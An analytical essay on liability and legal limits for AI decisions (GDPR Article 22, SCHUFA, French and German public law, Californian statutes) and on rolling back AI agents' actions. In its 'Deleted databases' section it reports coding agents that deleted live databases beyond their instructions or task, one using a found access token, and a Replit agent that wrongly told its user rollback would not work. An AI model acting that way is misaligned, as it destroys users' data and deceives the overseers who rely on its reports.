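An AI product often has several suppliers. For example, one company trains a model, another builds a claims agent on it, and an insurer buys the agent. *AI and liability does English law need to change*, from Mishcon de Reya, notes that contracts are likely to allocate liability at each link in this supply chain. Vendors' standard terms commonly disclaim any promise that outputs are correct, make the customer responsible for checking them, and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees.

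Suppose the insurer pays €200,000 a year for its agent, and a faulty update makes the agent pay 1,000 claims that the policies don't cover, averaging €1,400 each. The insurer loses €1.4 million if it can't get the money back from the claimants. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the insurer can recover at most €200,000 from the vendor, and only if the update breached the contract. The vendor is best placed to prevent the fault but bears at most a seventh of the loss.

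A contract can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's legal costs or damages. Chang points out that Workday already negotiates such terms with its customers, and argues that making vendors liable would only change the starting point for these negotiations. This argument is more persuasive for large customers than for small ones, which may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

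These contracts don't bind the person harmed. The insurer can't refuse to pay a claimant because its contract with the vendor caps the vendor's liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person either.

Running a downloaded model can leave the deployer with even less recourse. An insurer might do this to control the model and get identical outputs for identical inputs, but it may then have nobody to share the loss with if the model decides wrongly. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, and in Chang's analysis the publisher would probably not be the insurer's agent, because the insurer has not delegated anything to it.

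### The "responsibility gap"

Philosophers have asked whether anyone deserves blame for what an unpredictable machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can be responsible only for what they can know about and control. A machine that learns acquires behaviour that its maker didn't write and that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible for that behaviour would be unjust, and that the machine can't be responsible itself. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

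The most direct reply to the claim that AI creates a responsibility gap is that makers and operators control whether the machine is used at all. An insurer that lets an agent refuse claims, knowing that it makes errors, has chosen to expose claimants to that risk. This reply is stronger if the insurer skipped its tests or ignored complaints than if it took every reasonable precaution, since it is then hard to say what it did wrong. But it is also hard to say what a careful surgeon did wrong when a patient dies, and people don't usually conclude that surgery creates a responsibility gap.

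A second reply separates liability from blame. Employers must pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employers chose and supervised them carefully. Product liability also applies to careful manufacturers. Lawmakers can therefore ensure that someone compensates the victims of AI errors, whether or not anyone deserves blame. This answers Matthias's claim as far as compensation is concerned, but a payment may not satisfy a victim who wants someone to admit a wrong.

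Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible involves more than blame. People also demand explanations and changes in behaviour, and they can demand these from an organisation that did not foresee the harm. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some are welcome, because they spare people the burden of choosing when every option is terrible. This reason for welcoming gaps applies to few insurance claims.

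Matthias's argument is strongest when applied to moral blame. It gives little reason to think AI leaves people without a legal remedy, because many remedies don't require the defendant to have controlled or foreseen the particular error.

### Suing over one refused claim

In the earlier example, the insurer's AI agent wrongly refused a €1,400 storm damage claim in March under a reporting limit that only began in April. The claimant could consider suing the insurer, the company that provided the agent, or an employee.

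| Defendant | Most likely basis | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer (deployer) | Insurance contract | She had a valid policy, it covered the damage, and the repair cost €1,400 |
| Provider | Negligence | The provider had a duty to protect her from financial loss, it was careless, and this caused the refusal |
| Claims handler | Negligence | The handler personally had such a duty, was careless, and caused the refusal |

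Her claim against the insurer is by far the easiest. The insurer promised to pay for storm damage and did not, so she doesn't need to show that it was careless or explain how the agent works. The insurer can't defend itself by showing that it tested the agent thoroughly or that the provider caused the fault.

She may find it harder to recover other losses, such as the interest on a loan she took out to repair the roof. In England, an insurer must pay within a reasonable time and may owe damages if it doesn't. But it isn't liable for delay during a dispute if it shows that it had reasonable grounds for disputing the claim. An insurer that can't reconstruct why its agent refused would struggle to show this.

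The claimant has no contract with the model's provider, and courts in many countries are reluctant to hold a company liable in negligence for a stranger's purely financial loss. Even if she overcame this, she would need to know why the agent used the wrong limit. The model may have ignored the date on the policy, which could be the provider's fault, or the insurer may have loaded the April policy too early. The records that would settle this belong to the two companies. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help her, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an unpaid claim.

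If the agent acted alone, no handler took part in the decision. If a handler approved the refusal, the claimant could try to show that he was careless, but she would gain little because his employer already owes her the money and is better able to pay. The employer may still blame him internally.

Someone is clearly liable in this case, and the claimant doesn't need to sue the defendants whose fault would be hard to prove. A loan applicant is in a weaker position. A bank doesn't normally owe anyone a loan, so an applicant rejected because its model wrongly predicted she would default has no contract to rely on. Probably nobody is liable for the error unless the bank broke discrimination, data protection or lending law. But she would have no better claim if a loan officer had made the same honest misjudgement.

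## Which decisions does the law reserve to a person?

Several legal systems reserve certain decisions to people, however accurate the software is. A loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may therefore be able to object that no person took part in the decision, even though she usually can't recover damages for the mistake. These rules most often aim at contestability, which means the affected person can get someone to reconsider. Others protect her access to an explanation, an official's discretion, or the public's ability to hold someone accountable for the outcome.

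### Article 22 of the GDPR

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the regulation's preamble include software that automatically refuses online credit applications and recruitment software that works with no human involved. The rule applies to any type of technology, so it covers ten lines of code that refuse everyone who scores below 600 as well as an AI agent. It doesn't cover the drug factory's camera, which makes decisions about vials rather than people.

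A company could easily avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions if any human contact with the file were enough. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement therefore counts only if the person considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count.

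Article 22 allows fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore mainly protects the person's ability to challenge the result. Decisions based on health data or other sensitive information also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

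Germany has used the second exception for insurers. Its federal data protection act lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if the decision grants the customer's request. The insurer's agent could therefore pay a €1,400 storm damage claim without a handler, but to refuse the same claim that way, the insurer would need the claimant's explicit consent or a convincing argument that automation was necessary for the contract.

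The 2018 guidelines make it difficult to argue that automation is necessary. It isn't necessary if the company could achieve the same goal by effective, less intrusive means. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have no practical way to sort them by hand. The insurer's position is weaker because checking a day's claims takes 50 hours, the work of about seven full-time handlers, which is expensive but clearly possible.

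### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, a bank refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and to delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA gave the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the weights were a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender decides who gets a loan.

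The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice reasoned that applicants would have no effective protection if only the lender's step counted. The agency would escape the rule because it had only prepared the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

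The SCHUFA judgment is a problem for people who want AI only to advise. SCHUFA's system was only advisory, but the law can treat its score as the decision. How much the outcome depends on the software matters more than whether a person takes part at the end.

The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. A lender that refuses 980 of every 1,000 low-scoring applicants presumably draws strongly on the score, and one that refuses 500 after reading their files probably doesn't. But a high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, because even a loan officer who studies every file will usually agree with an accurate score. To distinguish her from a colleague who never opens the files, a court would need to know what information each saw and whether each was free to disagree.

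### The EU's proposed reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also have let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

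AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warned that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. An insurer that dismissed its claims handlers could then argue that it had no other way to perform its contracts. By contrast, Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, called the change to the necessity test the most useful clarification in the Commission's version of the article. This view has some merit. People could in principle make almost any decision that software makes, so if the mere possibility of using a person ruled out necessity, the contract exception would almost never apply.

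The EU's national governments, which negotiate through the Council, have since moved back towards the existing rule. An early compromise seemed to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, the digital rights group where Domínguez de Olazábal works. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, rewrites the article but keeps the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, along with the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. As Barczentewicz notes, this preserves the prohibition that the Court of Justice recognised in SCHUFA. The looser necessity test now appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide judges but is not binding in itself. The recital adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

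None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original wording. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that governments had agreed their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own. The Parliament had still not done so on 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

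### The UK's looser version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. For most automated decisions, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions and can usually rely on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires it to weigh its own aims against the effect on the person. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British insurer could let an agent refuse storm damage claims without human involvement, but it would have much less freedom with injury claims, which involve health data.

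The company must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

British law thus still protects people's ability to contest a decision, but mostly after it has been made. This favours people who complain. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses ten claims and two of the claimants contest the refusal. A person would then reconsider only those two claims. The other eight claimants have the same rights but don't use them, perhaps because they assume the refusal was correct. Under the EU rule, the insurer would first have to show that it was allowed to automate the refusals.

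### Public decisions in France

A public authority that refuses an allowance is using a power that the law gave it, and citizens can demand to know which rules it applied, whereas a bank that refuses a loan is mostly deciding what to do with its own money. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) depends on this difference. A group of senators had asked France's constitutional court to review a law that would let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess each case, and feared that a self-learning algorithm could rewrite its own rules, so that the authority wouldn't know which rules produced a decision.

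The court upheld the law. It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance, so the authority was not handing over its power to make rules. It also relied on three conditions. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. The citizen must be able to appeal within the administration, which can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm can't process sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions.

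The court drew two further limits from the duty to explain. First, an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. This is stricter than the rule for credit scoring in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where a court or regulator weighs the company's secret against the individual's right to an explanation. Second, an authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the citizen, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. The court concluded that an authority can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

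The French rule is narrower than a ban on machine learning, though people sometimes summarise it that way. A benefits office could retrain a model every year if it checked and approved each new version. A static language model wouldn't violate the ban either, because it doesn't revise itself, but it might still fail the underlying requirement that the office be able to explain its decisions. Even if the office freezes the model's parameters and writes its instructions, it may be unable to explain in detail why the model gave little weight to an applicant's letter.

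French law is stricter about courts. A court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour can't be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This rule dates back to 1978.

### Discretion in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful outcomes, as when it decides whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to its evaluation, as they do with some examination marks.

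Section 35a protects discretion, meaning an official's duty to consider the individual case. When the law gives an official a choice, she must use it. A program that applied the same result to every illegal building would be following a general policy, even if an official could lawfully have chosen each result.

An allowance that depends only on income and number of children meets the second condition, but ordinary code can already calculate it. The rule therefore allows automation mainly where a language model would add little, and excludes it where the model's ability to weigh varied facts might be useful.

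The decisions reserved to a person aren't quite the same as the decisions that require judgement. German law lets an authority ban an "unreliable" trader from doing business. Deciding who is unreliable takes judgement, but courts review that question in full and treat it as having one correct answer. If a statute allowed it, software could presumably make this finding without violating the second condition.

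German tax offices can assess a return fully automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. One such reason is that the taxpayer has filled in a free-text field meant for information that differs from the standard case. This lets taxpayers have a person look at their return before the decision, without having to appeal afterwards.

### The Australian tax office's letter

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned whether an authority had made a decision at all. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office income tax and a large interest charge. In December 2014 he received a letter saying that a payment of about A$839,000 by the end of January would settle his debt, including the interest. An official had entered information into a template but not checked the letter the computer produced. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax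 office later said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

The Federal Court's full bench ruled against Pintarich by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how authorities actually make decisions. He pointed out that automated systems already produced decisions with no human mental process behind them.

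The majority's test makes sense as a way to prevent a clerical error from binding the state, but it also makes authorities less accountable. An authority could disown an inconvenient letter because nobody had thought about it, and a citizen who wanted a court to review a harmful letter might find that there was no decision to review. Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot in a similar way and failed, but it is a private company, and private companies usually can't avoid an obligation by proving that nobody there had thought about it.

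Parliament can legislate for a computer's decision to count as an official's, whether or not any person went through a mental process to reach it. Australia's social security law, for example, lets the responsible official arrange for a computer program to make decisions and treats them as the official's own. The person affected then has a decision to challenge and an authority that must answer for it.

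### Medical care and dismissals in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. States have instead regulated particular decisions, often those where a mistake would be especially harmful. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software can't deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can do that, after considering the requesting clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

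Under SB 1120, an insurer may still let software approve a treatment. The German rule for insurers is similar, and so is the reason for it, since a patient who gets the treatment has nothing to contest. The insurer pays for a wrong approval, but a wrong refusal harms a patient who had no say in choosing the software. Above all, SB 1120 protects professional discretion by requiring a clinician to judge the individual patient instead of relying on what happened to similar patients in a dataset.

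California went further in September 2026 by banning employers from dismissing workers based solely on an AI's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 7, an earlier bill with a similar rule, in October 2025. The ban does more to make a person answerable for a dismissal than to protect jobs. Most Californian employees work "at will", so an employer can generally dismiss them for any lawful reason or for none. A manager may still be free to dismiss a worker because of a poor AI-generated performance score. But the worker can then identify who made the decision, and if she sues for discrimination, her lawyer can question that person under oath.

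### What if the person only clicks "approve"?

An objection to all these rules is that they protect only a formality. An organisation can let the AI decide and pay someone to confirm the results, and this may meet the legal requirement even if the reviewer doesn't try to find errors. Whether conscientious reviewers catch errors is a separate question.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 rejections of payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software had flagged the requests for rejection, but a licensed doctor had formally made every decision. Cigna replied that the process concerned payment for common, low-cost procedures after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care.

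SB 1120 requires the professional to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. A law that required only a doctor's signature would allow reviews that short. A similar Arizona law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

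European courts have also examined whether human involvement is more than a formality. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court treated the deactivations as automated decisions because Uber had not shown that staff involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber lost partly because it had to prove what its staff did. If the drivers had been required to prove that the review was only symbolic, they would have needed records that only Uber had.

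The objection is therefore wrong about what the better-drafted rules require, but often right about what happens in practice. Most people who receive a refusal never sue, and they can't tell whether anyone read the file. If nobody did, how much they lose depends on what the rule was meant to protect. A clerk who confirms every decision exercises no discretion, and her signature provides no reasons. But the public still has a named person to question, so some answerability remains, even if she can truthfully say only that she trusted the software.

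A token human approval can make a decision harder to contest than no approval at all, which gives a company that wants fewer complaints a reason to add one. The rights in Article 22 to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision apply only if the decision was solely automated, and the new British safeguards apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement. An applicant refused by the bank's model alone can demand that a person reconsider, but if a loan officer glances at the file and clicks "refuse", the bank can claim that a person has already decided, and she must dispute that claim before she gets any of these rights.

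Lawmakers could remove this incentive by letting people contest every significant decision, whether a person or a machine made it. Public law largely allows this already. A French or German citizen can generally challenge an official refusal in court without first proving that a machine wrote it.

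## Can an AI's decision be undone?

A right to contest a decision helps only if the organisation can reverse it. The organisation may be able to roll back the software, the data it changed or the position of the person affected, but the last is usually the hardest to restore. If the insurer wrongly refuses a €1,400 storm claim and pays it six months later, a claimant who borrowed the money at 20% a year has still paid €140 in interest.

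### Reinstalling the old version

Engineers often respond to a bad update by restoring the previous version. This is an advantage of software over people, since an insurer can't undo a claims handler's bad training. But restoring an old version can also make things worse, as it did in 2012 at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker whose trading software contained no AI.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an incomplete software update reactivated old code. Knight installed new code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg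 on again. Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once it had traded enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop. The software sent millions of orders to the market from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff tried to fix this by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they now activated Power Peg on those servers too. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the charges, as the SEC (2013) announced.

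Knight's old code had been safe only with the old orders. An insurer that restores last month's model could have a similar problem if the agent's instructions, the policy documents or the connected software have changed since, because nobody has tested that combination. It should archive the model with all of these and restore them as a set. It should stop the agent before restoring anything. Knight's software kept trading while technicians looked for the cause, and the SEC criticised the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

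### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases can reliably undo unfinished work by grouping several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. To move €100 between two accounts at the same bank, the database subtracts €100 from one balance and adds it to the other. If the power fails between these steps, the database aborts the transaction and restores the first balance. If both steps succeed, it commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent.

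An abort works only within the systems that take part in the transaction. Suppose the insurer lets its agent settle small accident claims as well. The agent approves a claim, pays the claimant €1,400 and tells a hospital that the insurer will cover her physiotherapy. An hour later, a handler notices that her policy had lapsed. The insurer's database can't abort a payment that has reached her bank or delete a message from the hospital's inbox.

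The usual solution is the saga pattern, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes. Engineers divide a long task into separate transactions and pair each with a compensating action that counteracts it. If the task fails partway, the software runs the compensating actions for the transactions it has completed.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
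|---|---|---|
| Mark the claim as approved | Restore the earlier entry | Nothing, if nobody has relied on the entry |
| Pay €1,400 | Ask the claimant to pay it back | She may have spent the money or dispute the error |
| Tell the hospital that the insurer will pay | Send a correction | The hospital may have started treatment |

The message is the hardest step to undo. If the agent sent medical details to the wrong hospital, a second message couldn't make the staff there forget them. A counter-payment can also be difficult, because a company may have no right to take the money back. Quoine, for example, lost the contract claim after it reversed B2C2's trades.

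Even a change to the insurer's own records may not be fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent reversing the action already has permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased the edits a colleague had made after the agent's. A program that merged the two versions kept the colleague's edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

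If the insurer restored Monday night's database on Wednesday night, it would lose two days of records, covering about 2,000 claims. It would do better to use the audit trail to find the affected entries and correct them individually.

### Paying twice

A compensating action also requires the agent to have an accurate record of what has already happened. Suppose a bank makes the €1,400 payment but the connection fails before the bank's confirmation reaches the agent. If the agent tries again, it may pay the claimant twice. If it gives up, it may record a successful payment as failed.

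*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated tasks, running each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried ended up repeating an action in 53% of trials.

Payment systems can prevent this with an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so the receiving server can detect and ignore the duplicate. In a simulated wire transfer, the agents recovered in every trial with these keys, compared with 65% of trials when they simply retried. But only three of the 12 tasks used servers that checked the keys, and duplicates still occurred in 45% of all trials. Logging on the agent's side barely helped, because the log couldn't show whether the other side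 had acted.

The main tests used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the ones an insurer could use in late 2026, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial models. A more capable model might check whether the payment went through, but it can do so only if the bank allows it. For this fault, the insurer's choice of payment system may therefore matter more than its choice of model.

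### Building an undo function for agents

Much of the research on undoing agents' actions builds on the argument by Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, that people often find it easier to check the result of an action than the proposal. They proposed letting the agent act first and giving the user a way to undo the result. This would appeal to an insurer that needs 50 hours to check a day's proposals, but only if checking results takes less time.

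Patil and colleagues' system, GoEX, can undo a database change in two ways. It can hold the transaction open until the user commits it, which is reliable but may make other users wait. Or it can have a language model write a reverse command, then test the command on a small imitation of the database before the user relies on it. For online services, GoEX looks for a known reverse command and has the model write one if there is none. They acknowledge that this gives no guarantee. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX restricts which services the agent can reach. They reported no success rates, so GoEX is better evidence that such a system can be built than that it works well.

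*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that keep closer track of the steps. SagaLLM plans compensating actions when it sets up a task, and STRATUS lists the actions taken so that a separate "Undo Agent" can reverse them.

Another approach is staged execution, in which the software prepares actions but holds them back until it has checked the whole task. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that changes a separate copy of the files and queues outgoing messages. For example, an agent investigating a fault might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could leak the password. Cordon checks how information moved between the steps before it releases the message.

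Chen and colleagues ran 45 tasks in which an agent would break a policy. Ordinary execution let the harmful action through every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and the researchers' own system, Cordon, stopped all 45. The researchers adapted the competing defences themselves, so an independent test might find a smaller advantage. Cordon can fully roll back only local changes. Once it releases a message, it can only record what happened and help with compensation.

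The insurer could hold the approval, the payment and the hospital message together until ordinary code had checked the policy dates. That check would have caught the lapsed policy, but not a mistake unrelated to dates, such as a misjudged photograph.

Organisations can't count on agents to restore an earlier state unprompted. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen did so in under 1% of cases on average unless someone told them to. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recover from a substantial share of their own errors. The two findings are compatible because an agent can often recover by changing what it does next, without restoring anything. For example, it can correct a wrong amount before submitting a payment form, which is much easier than retrieving the payment afterwards.

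Undo functions are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could reverse an external effect such as a payment.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software tools company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without his approval. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but according to the engineer Vanlightly, he tried it anyway and got his data back. Organisations should therefore check an agent's claims about data recovery against the system's actual recovery options.

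Replit's chief executive promised better rollback and automatic separation of development and live databases. Separation would have kept the agent away from the live data, which is safer than relying on rollback. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback covers the user's whole development environment, so using it can discard good work along with the error.

A more damaging case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the cloud provider Railway. Some rental companies then couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Computing's *AI coding agent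 goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. A person who deleted the same database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but Railway carried out commands from other software immediately. Railway eventually recovered all the data, but the rental companies had still lost those 30 hours.

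Railway already knew about the difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (Railway, 2026), about a deletion on 13 April, an employee told another customer that deletions by command were permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by command.

Backups don't always restore everything an AI deletes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. These incidents can't show how often agents delete things by mistake, because the press rarely covers tasks that go well.

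### Delays and limits

A delay window gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes irreversible. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, Railway's software calculates a deletion time and marks the data for deletion instead of removing it immediately. The insurer could similarly hold its agent's payments and refusal letters until the next morning. If refusals had jumped from 100 a day to 300, a manager could stop the letters before anyone received one.

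The delay helps only if someone notices the error in time. A single wrongful refusal among 100 would probably still go out the next morning. Delays also make honest claimants wait, and the insulin pump can't hold back a dose overnight. Software that reverses actions needs these deadlines as input. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services state with each response how long the action can be reversed and under what conditions.

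For actions that nobody can reverse, the organisation can withhold permission or require human approval. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in the least recoverable class. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI assistance, his ratings matched only 75. Where his rating differed, he usually judged the action harder to undo than the draft label had indicated.

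Requiring approval for every action that might be hard to reverse could remove much of the benefit of delegation. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rule to 1,209 recorded runs in which nothing malicious happened. The rule would have required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run. At that rate, the insurer's agent would need almost 1,600 approvals a day, though claims may need fewer approvals than the recorded tasks.

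The insurer could instead cap the possible loss. If the agent can pay up to €2,000 on each of 1,000 claims, a fault could cost €2 million in a day. A daily limit could reduce that to €300,000, if the payment software enforces it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. A payment cap also doesn't limit wrongful refusals.

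### Unwinding Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much work it can take to put people back where they were after a simple rule goes wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by taking a person's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and nothing while she was on benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government could then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

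The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that it couldn't lawfully base a debt on this averaging alone. Stopping the averaging was easier than reversing its effects. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had to refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

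The government could issue the refunds because it had records of who had paid what. Compensation took longer. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025, almost six years after the concession, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Refunds could not reverse every loss. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

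### What does AI add?

Knight and Robodebt caused harm quickly or on a large scale without AI. AI agents can bring the same speed and scale to work that people used to do slowly, such as reading claims. Engineers know which actions conventional software can take, so they can write a compensating action for each. An agent chooses its steps as it works, including some that nobody listed in advance. PocketOS, for example, had no reason to prepare for a database being deleted as part of an unrelated repair.

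This problem is smaller for the insurer than for a software company. A coding agent may be able to run almost any command, but a claims agent needs only a few tools, such as those for reading a file, updating a claim, making a payment and sending a letter. The insurer can test how to reverse each of these actions and give the agent no other tools. It must still choose which decisions to delegate. Payments are safer than refusals in this respect, because the insurer can ask for a wrong payment back, but after a wrongful refusal the claimant's losses can keep growing until somebody finds the mistake.

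## Do human checks preserve control and accountability?

The insurer could have a claims handler approve each decision first, and she might catch a wrongful refusal before it harms anyone. She can also use discretion, for instance by accepting a late claim from someone who spent a month in hospital, and the claimant can ask her to justify a refusal. A second check works best when the checker and the system make different mistakes. The handler's mistakes may differ from the agent's because she can phone the claimant or recognise a builder who pads his bills, while the agent only reads the file.

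A reviewer's approval means little unless she has enough information, competence and time to judge the AI agent's decision, and the authority to reject it. If she sees only the agent's summary, she can't tell that the agent misread a photograph. She is also likely to stop overturning decisions if her manager counts each reversal against her.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns most of these needs into duties for high-risk systems, which will include the bank's credit model from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on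 automated output. How much oversight is necessary depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

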